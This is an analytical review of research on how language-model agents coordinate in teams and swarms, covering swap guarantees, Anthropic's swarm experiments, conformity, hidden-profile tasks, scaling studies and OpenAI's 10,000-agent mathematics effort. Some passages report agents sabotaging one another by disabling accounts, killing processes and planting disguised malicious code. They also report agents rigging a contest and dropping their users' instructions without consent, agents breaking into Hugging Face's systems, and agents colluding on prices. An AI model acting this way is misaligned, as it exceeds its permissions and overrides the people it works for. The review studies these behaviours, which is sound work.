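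The guarantee covers a new agent only after developers blend it with the old one, and the blend must stay within a KL limit of the old agent's behaviour in every state. Most of the published swaps used a limit of 0.01. By a standard inequality, the probabilities that the blend and the old agent give to any set of next actions can then differ by at most $\sqrt{0.01/2}$, or about 7 percentage points. The blended agent therefore starts out behaving much like the one it replaces. Developers can't blend an agent that another company controls. The blend is also harder to calculate when the models divide text into different tokens, as Qwen and LLaMA do. The proof also assumes that every agent sees the same state, so it doesn't cover the private information that makes Hanabi hard.

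Even for a suitable newcomer, the guarantee is weak. The old policy's average advantage is zero, so apart from estimation error, an update within the limit can make $L_i$ no larger than $A_{\max}\sqrt{2\delta_i}/(1-\gamma)$. The deduction for the same update is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times this maximum. If $\gamma$ is above one half, the deduction is greater than any possible gain, so the formula can only bound how much the team might lose. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the deduction is nine times the maximum gain, and reinforcement learning on language models usually uses a $\gamma$ close to 1.

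Xie and colleagues started with a team of three Qwen3-4B models. They averaged the team's scores on two years of AIME problems and a test of asking for missing information.

| Change to the team | Average score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| One agent replaced with Qwen3-0.6B | 51.9 |
| One agent replaced with LLaMA 3.1-8B | 55.9 |
| One agent replaced with Gemma-3-12B | 59.7 |
| Two agents replaced with Qwen3-8B | 66.9 |
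| All three agents replaced with Qwen3-8B | 70.4 |

The teams continued training after each swap, so these scores don't show how well the new models worked with their teammates before further training. The largest gain came from replacing the whole team with bigger models, which doesn't test whether a model can join an existing team. Swapping in two 8-billion-parameter Qwen models did about as well as training the same mixture from scratch, which reached 66.5 per cent. That would make the method useful for upgrading a team. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's text and table give slightly different scores for several swaps.

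### Familiar partners and strangers

There is clear evidence that joint training with fixed partners can produce agents that excel together but fail with strangers. The evidence that broad single-agent training does better with strangers is much weaker. In Overcooked and Hanabi, the agents that worked best with people had also trained with partners for a joint reward. They did better because their training discouraged them from relying on one partner's arbitrary habits. Ramesh and colleagues show that general language models can cooperate without practice, but they don't compare them with models that trained together. An agent also needs to judge how far to trust a stranger, and neither kind of training ensures that it can.

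The better choice depends partly on how often an agent will meet strangers. Suppose a specialist agent scores 24 with its training partner and 2.5 with anyone else, while a general agent scores 15 with everyone. The specialist has the higher average only if strangers make up less than about 42 per cent of its partners, since (24 − 15)/(24 − 2.5) ≈ 0.42. A third agent that scores 24 with its training partner and 22 with strangers would beat the general agent whatever the share of strangers. The three agents' scores roughly match the Hanabi results for SAD, the better language models and the best version of other-play, respectively, but the experiments used different kinds of stranger, so the calculation is only an illustration.

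To compare the approaches directly, researchers could train one copy of a language model alone on a broad range of tasks, another with one fixed partner, and a third with many changing partners. They would then pair each copy with people and with models from other companies. If the copy trained alone worked better with these new partners than the copy trained with a fixed partner, but worse than the copy trained with changing partners, the problem would be too little variety in joint training, which developers could fix without giving up training agents together.

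## Coordination in models with no disclosed joint training

Developers rarely publish the mix of tasks on which they train their leading models, so experiments on finished models can show how well they coordinate but not which training produced that ability. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown added to the uncertainty by saying, according to Understanding AI, that the company now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents. When a model coordinates well, the cause could be incidental transfer or joint training that the developer hasn't described. Poor coordination is easier to interpret because it shows that the model's training, whatever it included, wasn't enough.

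### Searching for flaws and building a game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments on Claude models. In one, 45 agents received the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all could post to a forum and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, independent agents each searched a part of the code assigned by the researchers.

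With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 102,000 tokens per flaw for the swarm and 310,000 for the independent agents. But the independent agents had to search in the core directories, and roughly half of the swarm's flaws were outside them. Dividing all of the swarm's tokens by only the flaws it found in those directories gives about 200,000 tokens per flaw. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure, which seems fair because the independent agents' figure depends on only 21 flaws. Independent agents with the same freedom to choose where to search would have been a better control.

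The swarm's members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The swarm and the independent agents found only 12 flaws in common, so Anthropic describes the two methods as largely complementary, although those 12 were more than half of the flaws the independent agents found.

These agents could miss a flaw without harming anyone else's work. Anthropic made them depend on each other more by asking swarms of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. The agents shared a code repository and proposed changes through pull requests, which add a set of edits to the main version once someone merges them. The researchers measured the fraction of pull requests that the agents merged and how far they worked on the same files. If $w_f$ is the fraction of file $f$ that an agent wrote, its code-sharing score is

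$$\frac{\sum_f w_f(1-w_f)}{\sum_f w_f}$$

An agent that wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another scores (0.09 + 0.09)/1 = 0.18, while an agent that wrote every line of its files scores zero.

In swarms of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. The agents' changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by each keeping to its own files, which Malone and Crowston would call avoiding dependencies rather than managing them. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with a relatively high level of shared code.

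The swarms produced similar results whether they were only told to form teams, were given a list of teams to form, or had one agent as chief executive. All the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and a pace no human player could follow. A high merge rate therefore shows that the agents' changes were technically compatible, which is a fairly low standard for teamwork.

Other coding agents have also struggled with shared work. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared a job in CooperBench, a test from Stanford researchers.

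### Identical choices and conformity

In theory, copies of one model should do well when they need to match and badly when they need to differ. Anthropic found many cases of unwanted matching. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the task in another run was to build something impressive, over half the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects made similar mistakes, even though they could have warned each other.

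When agents make identical choices, they can overload a shared resource as well as waste effort. Agents that managed job queues on a system with limited capacity, and had no other way to coordinate, wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but all lose if everyone defects, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time. In a pricing game, acting alike helped them keep prices high. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

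De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how strongly models follow a majority when nothing else favours either option. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions, assigned at random. The software then picks one agent at a time, shows it everyone's current opinion and asks it to choose again. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody tells them to agree. If $N_+$ agents of $N$ hold the first opinion and $N_-$ hold the second, the average opinion is $m = (N_+ - N_-)/N$. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent picks the first opinion is close to

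$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

where $\beta$ is the "majority force". Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, so that $m = 0.2$. An agent with $\beta = 0$ tosses a coin, one with $\beta = 1$ joins the majority 60 per cent of the time, and one with $\beta = 3$ joins it 77 per cent of the time. The same equation describes how atoms line up in a magnet. It implies that a group stays divided if $\beta$ is below 1 and agrees completely, and quickly, if $\beta$ is above roughly $(\ln N)/2$. That is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

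In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, and Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, $\beta$ falls as the group grows, so each has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $\beta$ was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The models did about equally well on simple counting tasks, so miscounting probably doesn't explain the differences.

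Agreement of this kind isn't cooperation. A few lines of code that copy the majority opinion would have an infinite $\beta$ and do better than every model in the study. The agents had no goal, reward, private information or work to divide, so an agent could never lose anything by conforming. After *Science Advances* published the study, De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the agents have one precondition for teamwork but haven't shown that they can do complicated jobs together. Conformity could even hinder teamwork, because 30 agents with 30 tasks need to make different choices, and a group with a bad habit needs someone to depart from it. De Marzo also described later work in which groups of individually well-behaved agents settled into bad collective behaviour through conformity alone, and continued it after the researchers reversed the conditions that had caused it.

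### Facts that only one agent knows

Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to test whether a group can overcome a mistaken majority. Suppose four people choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A, and each knows one different strength of candidate B. Everyone prefers A at first, and they can see that B has four strengths to A's three only if they pool what they know.

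Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four agents, who discussed decisions about hiring, investment and property and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85 per cent of episodes, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. Each model took part in 400 episodes, so the gap is much too large to be due to chance. Random choice would have been right 50 per cent of the time, so the weaker groups usually chose the option that the shared facts favoured, even after discussion. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, which shows that these models could reason about the evidence. In the groups, the unshared facts either never came up in discussion or failed to change the vote.

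Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a study from Emory and Stanford in which teams of AI agents fell short of their most capable member even when the researchers had told them who the expert was. The agents tended to average the expert's opinion with everyone else's, and larger teams did this more.

More trust would not be a general solution. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody had warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could catch the liar by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent at higher rates of lying, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

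An agent that trusted everyone less might do better on the scout test but worse on a hidden-profile task. Mythos 5 did well on both, which suggests that it is better at judging when a report deserves trust. But the scouts were scripts, so that test measures only how an agent responds to reports, not whether several agents can build trust in each other.

### Agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic based its harshest test on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model shared a machine, and each had to convert the same Python program into a different language. The copies started with no information about each other. They had four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes per model.

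All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and they began sabotaging each other. They disabled each other's user accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended when one agent locked the others out, or didn't end at all. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of episodes. Agents that reached a truce typically worked out that they had conflicting instructions, removed their malicious code, left each other notes of apology and asked a person to decide.

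The 98 per cent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because in some runs with it and with Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and only later restored the others' access. Users also wouldn't always want a truce. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to test which language ran fastest and let the winner keep the program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. When it won, the others accepted the result and gave up their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to the contest.

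### Coordination and general capability

Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual agents naturally produces coordination, but its own results contradict a strong version of this claim. It reports that scores on hidden profiles rise with model intelligence, that newer models were better at detecting the lying scout, and that the latest Mythos model nearly always reached a truce. De Marzo and colleagues similarly found that models with higher scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning could reach agreement in larger groups.

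The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that intelligence isn't enough for coordination. Mythos Preview belongs to Anthropic's most capable class but shared less code than Sonnet 5. The agents in the weaker hidden-profile groups could each solve the problem almost perfectly alone. Greater capability has also made some failures worse, because a Mythos agent can lock out a rival faster.

The trend is also hard to interpret. Anthropic tested only its own models, which differ in training as well as capability. The hidden-profile scores jump from 36 per cent or less to 85 per cent with one model, rather than climbing steadily. Training on group tasks could produce such a jump, and so could a general improvement in reasoning about what others know.

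Stronger models might also score better in team tests just because they are better at the underlying work. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reduces this problem by scoring each model's teamwork only on tasks that it can do alone. Some of the problem remains, because among models that could do at least 97 per cent of the tasks alone, the team tests were still somewhat harder on tasks that more models failed alone. The rank correlation was only −0.18 overall but −0.53 in tests of "taking over". Anthropic's hidden-profile task avoids most of this problem because every model was close to perfect alone.

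### One strong agent or a team with the same compute

A team could coordinate well and still use computing power poorly. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) compared lone agents with four kinds of team while keeping the instructions, tools and compute budget the same. The study extends the 180 configurations that Kim and Liu described to 260, where each configuration is a combination of model, benchmark and arrangement of agents. Its nine models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from weak ones to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

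In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator. Members of a decentralised team debate with each other, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct contact between members. The preprint of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gives average success rates for each benchmark, shown here in per cent:

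| Benchmark | Lone agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34 | 35 | 28 |

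Financial analysis divides well among agents. One can read news and regulation, another can read company filings, and a third can look at the effect on operations, before the orchestrator combines their findings. Crafting does not divide well. To make a wall, a lone agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts it. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory (which every agent could already see) to another and the crafting to a third, but only the third agent's work was necessary.

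The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well the lone agent did. In the fitted model, the part of performance that depends on the number of agents $n$ is proportional to

$$(0.040 - 0.236\,P)\,\log(1+n)$$

where $P$ is the lone agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. Extra agents stop helping where the bracket reaches zero, at $P = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 per cent. A lone agent that already does better than this has fewer failures for a team to fix, while the cost of coordination remains.

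The exact threshold is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that alone could move the break-even point from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. There are also exceptions, such as Workbench, where lone agents solved 63 per cent of tasks and decentralised teams solved 66 per cent. Kim and colleagues report that the threshold was correct in 94 per cent of validation configurations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but they call it a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle. The full model explains only 37 per cent of the variation in results not used to fit it.

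Other comparisons with equal budgets also give mixed results. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team and a single agent both solved 73.9 per cent of household tasks in ALFWorld, even when the team got two to three times as much compute. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) gave a team and a lone Claude Opus 5.5 agent the same budget to speed up a program for graphics processors. After each had spent $300, the team had made the program 2.13 times as fast and the lone agent had made it 1.65 times as fast. On another task, the two were almost level after spending $200 each.

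A team can get better results when cost matters less. The company Cohere tested teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on rebuilding 200 programs whose code they couldn't read. @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？*, a Japanese article about the study, gives scores of 52.1 per cent for a lone agent and 61.8 per cent for a team with minimal instructions. More detailed instructions raised the lone agent's score to 57.7 per cent, closing more than half of the gap. The Sol teams cost four to seven times as much as a lone agent. Cohere's paper, *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), reports that the teams gained most on the easier tasks.

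### Teams that build on each other's discoveries

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) found larger and more surprising gains. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, put identical agents into a shared workspace with no orchestrator and no fixed roles. Each agent worked on the whole task and posted its results and failures to a common log. The researchers compared the team with the best result from the same number of agents working alone, each with the same resources as a team member.

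| Task | Model | Best of the independent agents | Communicating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, three agents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.4% of games solved | 4.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, five agents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2% of games solved | 8.0% |
| Packing shapes into a rectangle, four agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Score of 0.893 | 0.922 |
| Shrinking a program that reads handwritten digits, four agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |

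ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to discover the rules. On one game, FT09, a single agent succeeded in 6 of 64 attempts. The chance that three attempts picked at random from these include at least one success is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{58}{3}}{\binom{64}{3}} \approx 26 \text{ per cent}$$

but a team of three solved the game 90 per cent of the time. On another, LP85, all 64 single attempts failed and teams of five succeeded 65 per cent of the time. Matching the overall rate of the five-agent teams would take 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens as the team used. The gains were concentrated, however. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at all, and FT09 and LP85 account for over four-fifths of their total.

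Park and colleagues think that communication helps when agents can check progress and have time to use what they learn. If one agent clears a level, the others know that its method works and can start from there. But communication is a burden at first, and the independent agents were ahead until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, but the two studies hold different things constant. Kim and colleagues fixed the limit for the whole team, so each member got fewer steps than the lone agent. Park and colleagues gave every agent a full allowance, for up to 96 hours on the digit task, so their teams had much more room to make up for the effort spent communicating. They also counted a game as solved if any agent solved it, while the teams of Kim and colleagues had to produce one combined answer, and the independent teams did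 so without comparing the parts.

The tasks differ as well. An orchestrator that splits a crafting job into three pieces creates dependencies between them. Agents that all attempt the whole game don't have these dependencies, and a teammate's discovery can only save them work. Sonnet 4.6 alone also solved fewer than 1 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 games, far below the 45 per cent threshold in Kim and colleagues' rule, so the rule would favour a team there too. The newer GPT-6 Astra does well on these games by itself, so a team would have little to add.

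The two studies agree on the kind of task they both tested. On Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues found almost no gain from independent teams and a loss from centralised ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Park and colleagues found that two communicating agents did no better than two separate attempts. They suggest that the feedback in these tasks may not reliably show which of two partial solutions is better.

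Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested how large such teams should be. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, on 12 long tasks with automatic scoring and compared 100 separate agents with ten teams of ten. The best team beat the best separate agent on 10 of the 12 tasks. If scores are roughly normal, the expected best result from $B$ agents in teams of $k$ is

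$$V_k(B) = \mu_k + \sigma_k\, a_{B/k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of one team's score, and $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. On a machine-learning task, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with 8.5. The best of 100 agents should then score about 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 82, and the best of ten teams about 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92. The teams have fewer chances at a lucky result, but their higher average more than makes up for it.

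A single team of 100 makes only one attempt at a task. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a team this size, it did worse than ten teams of ten, and on average it did worse than a single team of 64. They had only one to five runs for each large size. The forum's index in these teams listed only the newest and unread posts, so the decline may partly reflect a crowded forum.

Giving a lone agent 12 hours instead of 6 on the same machine-learning task raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while having two agents work together for 6 hours added 5.4 points. Adding a manager made teams perform worse on the three tasks with reported results. The workers had to wait for the manager and couldn't hear from each other. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams without a manager.

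Neither study shows that the models had learned to coordinate in training, because the researchers supplied part of the coordination themselves. Park and colleagues' software made each agent claim a numbered slot. Their prompt told agents to choose an approach that nobody else had taken, to adopt a teammate's method only if it had produced a clearly better result, and then to keep one difference of their own. These rules directly address the problem of identical choices. The digit task is also harder to interpret because GPT-5.6 Sol's developer trains some models to work with other agents.

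Wang and colleagues gave their teams of agents a forum but no assigned roles, and the agents developed some habits by themselves. Within the first hour, agents began tagging their reports with labels such as "WIN" and "FAIL". On one task, after one agent started announcing its experiments before running them, 88 per cent of its teammates did the same. The agents copied solutions just as readily. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best answer within ten minutes. Such copying spreads a good idea quickly but leaves fewer agents looking for a better one.

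## What laboratories report about training agents to work together

In August 2025, Epoch AI forecast that AI companies would stop writing agents' roles by hand and train models to coordinate instead. Its main example of hand-written roles was Anthropic's research system, in which prompts set the number of agents and what each one did. The system still beat a single agent on Anthropic's own test, and running tool calls in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90 per cent.

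Epoch AI argued partly by analogy with step-by-step reasoning. People used to get better answers from GPT-4 by telling it to reason this way, until training made such prompts unnecessary. Similarly, a model trained in teamwork could decide for itself how to split a job, and could learn not to start 50 agents for a simple one. Epoch AI also expected companies to want more parallel work because it saves memory. An agent that does five subtasks in a row still keeps the text of the first four in memory during the fifth, while five separate agents each keep only their own. Epoch AI thought that within a year or two companies might announce models explicitly trained to coordinate.

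The forecast was right about what companies would do. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 as an orchestrator, and OpenAI confirmed in 2026 that it trains its leading models to work with other agents. But companies may train models this way because they expect a benefit, so their decision isn't evidence that the training works better than good prompts.

### OpenAI's training and Noam Brown's account of it

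OpenAI's Noam Brown built programs that play poker and Diplomacy, a negotiation board game, before he worked on reasoning models. He said in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (June 2025) that OpenAI had a team working on both cooperation and competition between agents. He compared current AI systems to cavemen, arguing that people now achieve more than cavemen did because billions of them have cooperated and competed over thousands of years, and that AI models might gain in the same way. He thought earlier multi-agent research relied too much on hand-made rules and neglected the "bitter lesson", the view that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

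Brown also said in that interview that he had once believed an agent needs a separate, explicit model of what other agents will do. He now thought that larger models develop this understanding by themselves, which is an argument for transfer. He warned against expecting too much from self-play, which had produced superhuman Go players. In a two-player zero-sum game, he explained, self-play leads to a minimax strategy, one that doesn't lose on average to any opponent. In other settings, such a strategy is too defensive to be useful, and self-play can produce strange behaviour. If he is right, developers can't get good teammates just by making copies of a model compete.

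OpenAI described its training in an August 2026 technical report on an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI trains its frontier models to communicate through a collaboration tool, which lets a model start a small number of sub-agents, give them tasks and exchange information with them. OpenAI believes that the habit of collaborating spread to settings where the model didn't have the tool.

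Brown gave more detail in September in *Noam Brown*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast (Patel, 2026). According to *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%* (林, 2026), a Chinese translation of parts of the interview, he contrasted OpenAI's method with the usual arrangement of an orchestrator and sub-agents. In most such systems, the sub-agents can't contact each other, even when one has information another needs. A sub-agent that doesn't understand its instructions has to either stop and send back a question or guess.

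OpenAI gives its agents much less structure. An agent can message another at any time, and the message goes straight into the recipient's context, the text the model is working from. The agents get a few similar tools and work out the rest for themselves. Brown compared the result to people working together on Slack, an office messaging service. Some groups developed hierarchies, with agents that acted rather like middle managers. Brown says that no one prescribed these structures, but that OpenAI gave the agents some guidance on sensible ways to communicate and that they had learned about organisations from human writing. Some of this behaviour may therefore have come from ordinary pretraining rather than multi-agent training.

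Brown also says that OpenAI deliberately made its models highly cooperative by training them in environments where several agents work together. This is very probably explicit multi-agent training as defined above. But neither his description nor the technical report specifies the reward, so it is unclear whether all the agents in a group learn from the joint result or only the one that started the others.

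Brown called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". According to Understanding AI, he said that OpenAI had trained its earlier reasoning models to think alone, that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning, and that they seemed to prefer working by themselves. This is the most direct evidence on transfer in any laboratory's statements, and it counts against transfer, because strong solo training had apparently produced a habit that made teamwork harder. The habit is easy to explain. A model rewarded for completing a long chain of reasoning gains nothing from an interruption, so it never practises stopping to read a message and then resuming.

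The remark is an anecdote without published measurements, and it doesn't show that the models needed a team reward. The problem may have been the unfamiliar messages, as with the separately trained agents in the route-planning experiment, and solo tasks with useful interruptions might have fixed it. Brown mainly attributed OpenAI's later success to its models becoming more general and more powerful, which favours transfer as the explanation. Understanding AI suspects that OpenAI also changed something else, given how hard he said the training was.

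### Ten thousand agents on one mathematics problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* describes OpenAI's counterexample, in which a fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and it forms a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a language in which software can check each step. Other experts had not yet verified the result independently when HotNews.ro's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă de matematică* reported it.

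The agents all used the same unreleased model. They worked in groups whose members could communicate with each other, and they could run code. Over 88 hours they used 130 billion tokens and exchanged nearly 3 million messages, at a cost of around $10 million at current prices. Each agent averaged 13 million tokens and about 300 messages, or one message every 18 minutes. The agents used about 43,000 tokens for every message, so they probably spent most of their effort on their own work, although one message may have kept many agents from pursuing an approach that wouldn't work.

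Patel was surprised that such a large group lost so little to the difficulties of working in parallel. Brown replied that OpenAI doesn't have good science on groups of this size. It had not tried the problem with a single agent, and he couldn't say whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well, because thorough experiments at this scale cost too much. He attributed the result mainly to a very powerful general model and gave the multi-agent method less than 10 per cent of the credit.

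His judgement deserves some weight because a researcher who works on multi-agent systems has no obvious reason to play them down. But it isn't a measurement, and it is hard to say what a share of the credit would mean if the result depended on both the model and the swarm. For example, a weak model might never find the proof, however many copies OpenAI ran, while a strong model might find it alone but need years.

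Earlier progress in mathematics doesn't settle the matter either. *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, 许's Chinese summary of the interview, reports that Brown measures this progress by how long a human mathematician would need for the problems that models can solve. This was about 5 seconds for school problems, 1 minute for a harder test called MATH, 10 minutes for AIME and 100 minutes for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The time grew roughly tenfold a year, so he expected the first Millennium Prize Problem to be solved around 2028. It may have been solved sooner because the model was better than the trend predicted, or because OpenAI ran 10,000 copies of it at once.

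OpenAI may also have benefited from a hint about where to look. It began the project on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved major problems. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, the rumours were probably about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked on the mathematics in his spare time. They had solved three closely related problems, and Buckmaster said a mathematician and a language model could now do the work in a month. OpenAI used the same broad approach, which Buckmaster says almost nobody else was pursuing. The company says it hadn't seen their papers before they became public. Their results don't solve the full problem, but they suggest that a much smaller effort can get close with a promising approach.

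### How output grows with the number of agents

OpenAI has better evidence on small groups. Brown regards GPT-5.6 as OpenAI's first model with a real multi-agent system, an optional "Ultra" mode that runs four agents by default. On some benchmarks, four agents finished in half the time that one agent took, but they used twice as much computation, so users paid twice as much. Groups of 16 followed a similar pattern but were slightly less efficient.

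Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compares such results with economists' estimates for human teams. If one agent produces output $A$ in a given time, $N$ agents produce

$$Y(N) = A\,N^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how well the work divides. Economists call it the "stepping on toes" parameter. At $\lambda = 1$, 100 agents produce 100 times as much as one. Ord puts $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for people. Brown's example of four agents working twice as fast gives $4^{\lambda} = 2$, so $\lambda = 0.5$, the bottom of Ord's range.

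By the same formula, $N$ agents that work $N^{\lambda}$ times as fast as one agent need $N^{1-\lambda}$ times as many agent-hours for the same job. The table shows the results for both ends of Ord's range.

| Number of agents | Output compared with one agent, λ = 0.5 | Output compared with one agent, λ = 0.7 | Agent-hours for the same job, λ = 0.5 | Agent-hours for the same job, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
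| 4 | 2 times | 2.6 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 16 | 4 times | 7 times | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times | 10 times | 4 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 631 times | 100 times | 16 times |

Each new agent adds less than the one before. In a group of 100, the last agent adds 5 to 18 per cent of what the first produced alone.

If the formula held for the Navier–Stokes work, a lone agent would have needed between one and six years to do what the swarm of 10,000 did in 88 hours. A group of 1,000 would have needed about 12 to 18 days, and between a third and a half as many agent-hours as the swarm. These figures are illustrative, because the largest group in the tests that Brown described had only 16 agents.

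A formula like this also has no upper limit, but the speedup from adding agents to a real job often does. If a lone agent spends a third of its time on steps that have to happen in order, such as waiting for one experiment before designing the next, adding agents can't make the job more than three times as fast. Brown gives a similar reason for doubting that swarms will suddenly make AI research 100 times faster, although he doesn't rule out a threefold gain.

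The exponent depends on the task as well as the model. Brown says web research divides extremely well among agents and mathematics fairly well. He guesses that 10,000 agents would not help much with writing a novel. An estimate from one set of benchmarks may therefore be badly wrong for other work.

Anthropic has tested somewhat larger groups, of up to 100 agents, according to Understanding AI's report on the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the company's tests of the model. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to 10. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time.

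This is compatible with Ord's estimate that 100 agents produce three to five times as much as 10. Ord estimates how much work a group does in a given time, while a test score stops rising once the group has solved everything it can. By his estimate, 10 agents would need about 6 to 10 hours to do what 100 agents do in two, and after that the larger group would have little advantage. The small gains beyond 10 agents therefore don't necessarily mean that the larger groups coordinated badly.

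Anthropic's larger groups seem to have mostly saved time, while Park and colleagues' teams also gained in other ways on some tasks. Understanding AI points out that much AI research resembles the long, checkable tasks on which those teams did best, so research swarms might lose less from agents getting in each other's way than Ord's range implies.

### Separating a better model from better teamwork

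None of these results compares the same model with and without multi-agent training. OpenAI and Anthropic changed the number of agents but kept the model the same, so their results show what a larger group adds but not where the agents' ability to coordinate came from.

Ord's formula can help separate general ability from coordination, because general ability raises $A$, the output of one agent, while better coordination should raise $\lambda$. A laboratory could train two copies of one model equally on the same tasks, one in groups and the other alone, and then run each copy in groups of 1, 4 and 16.

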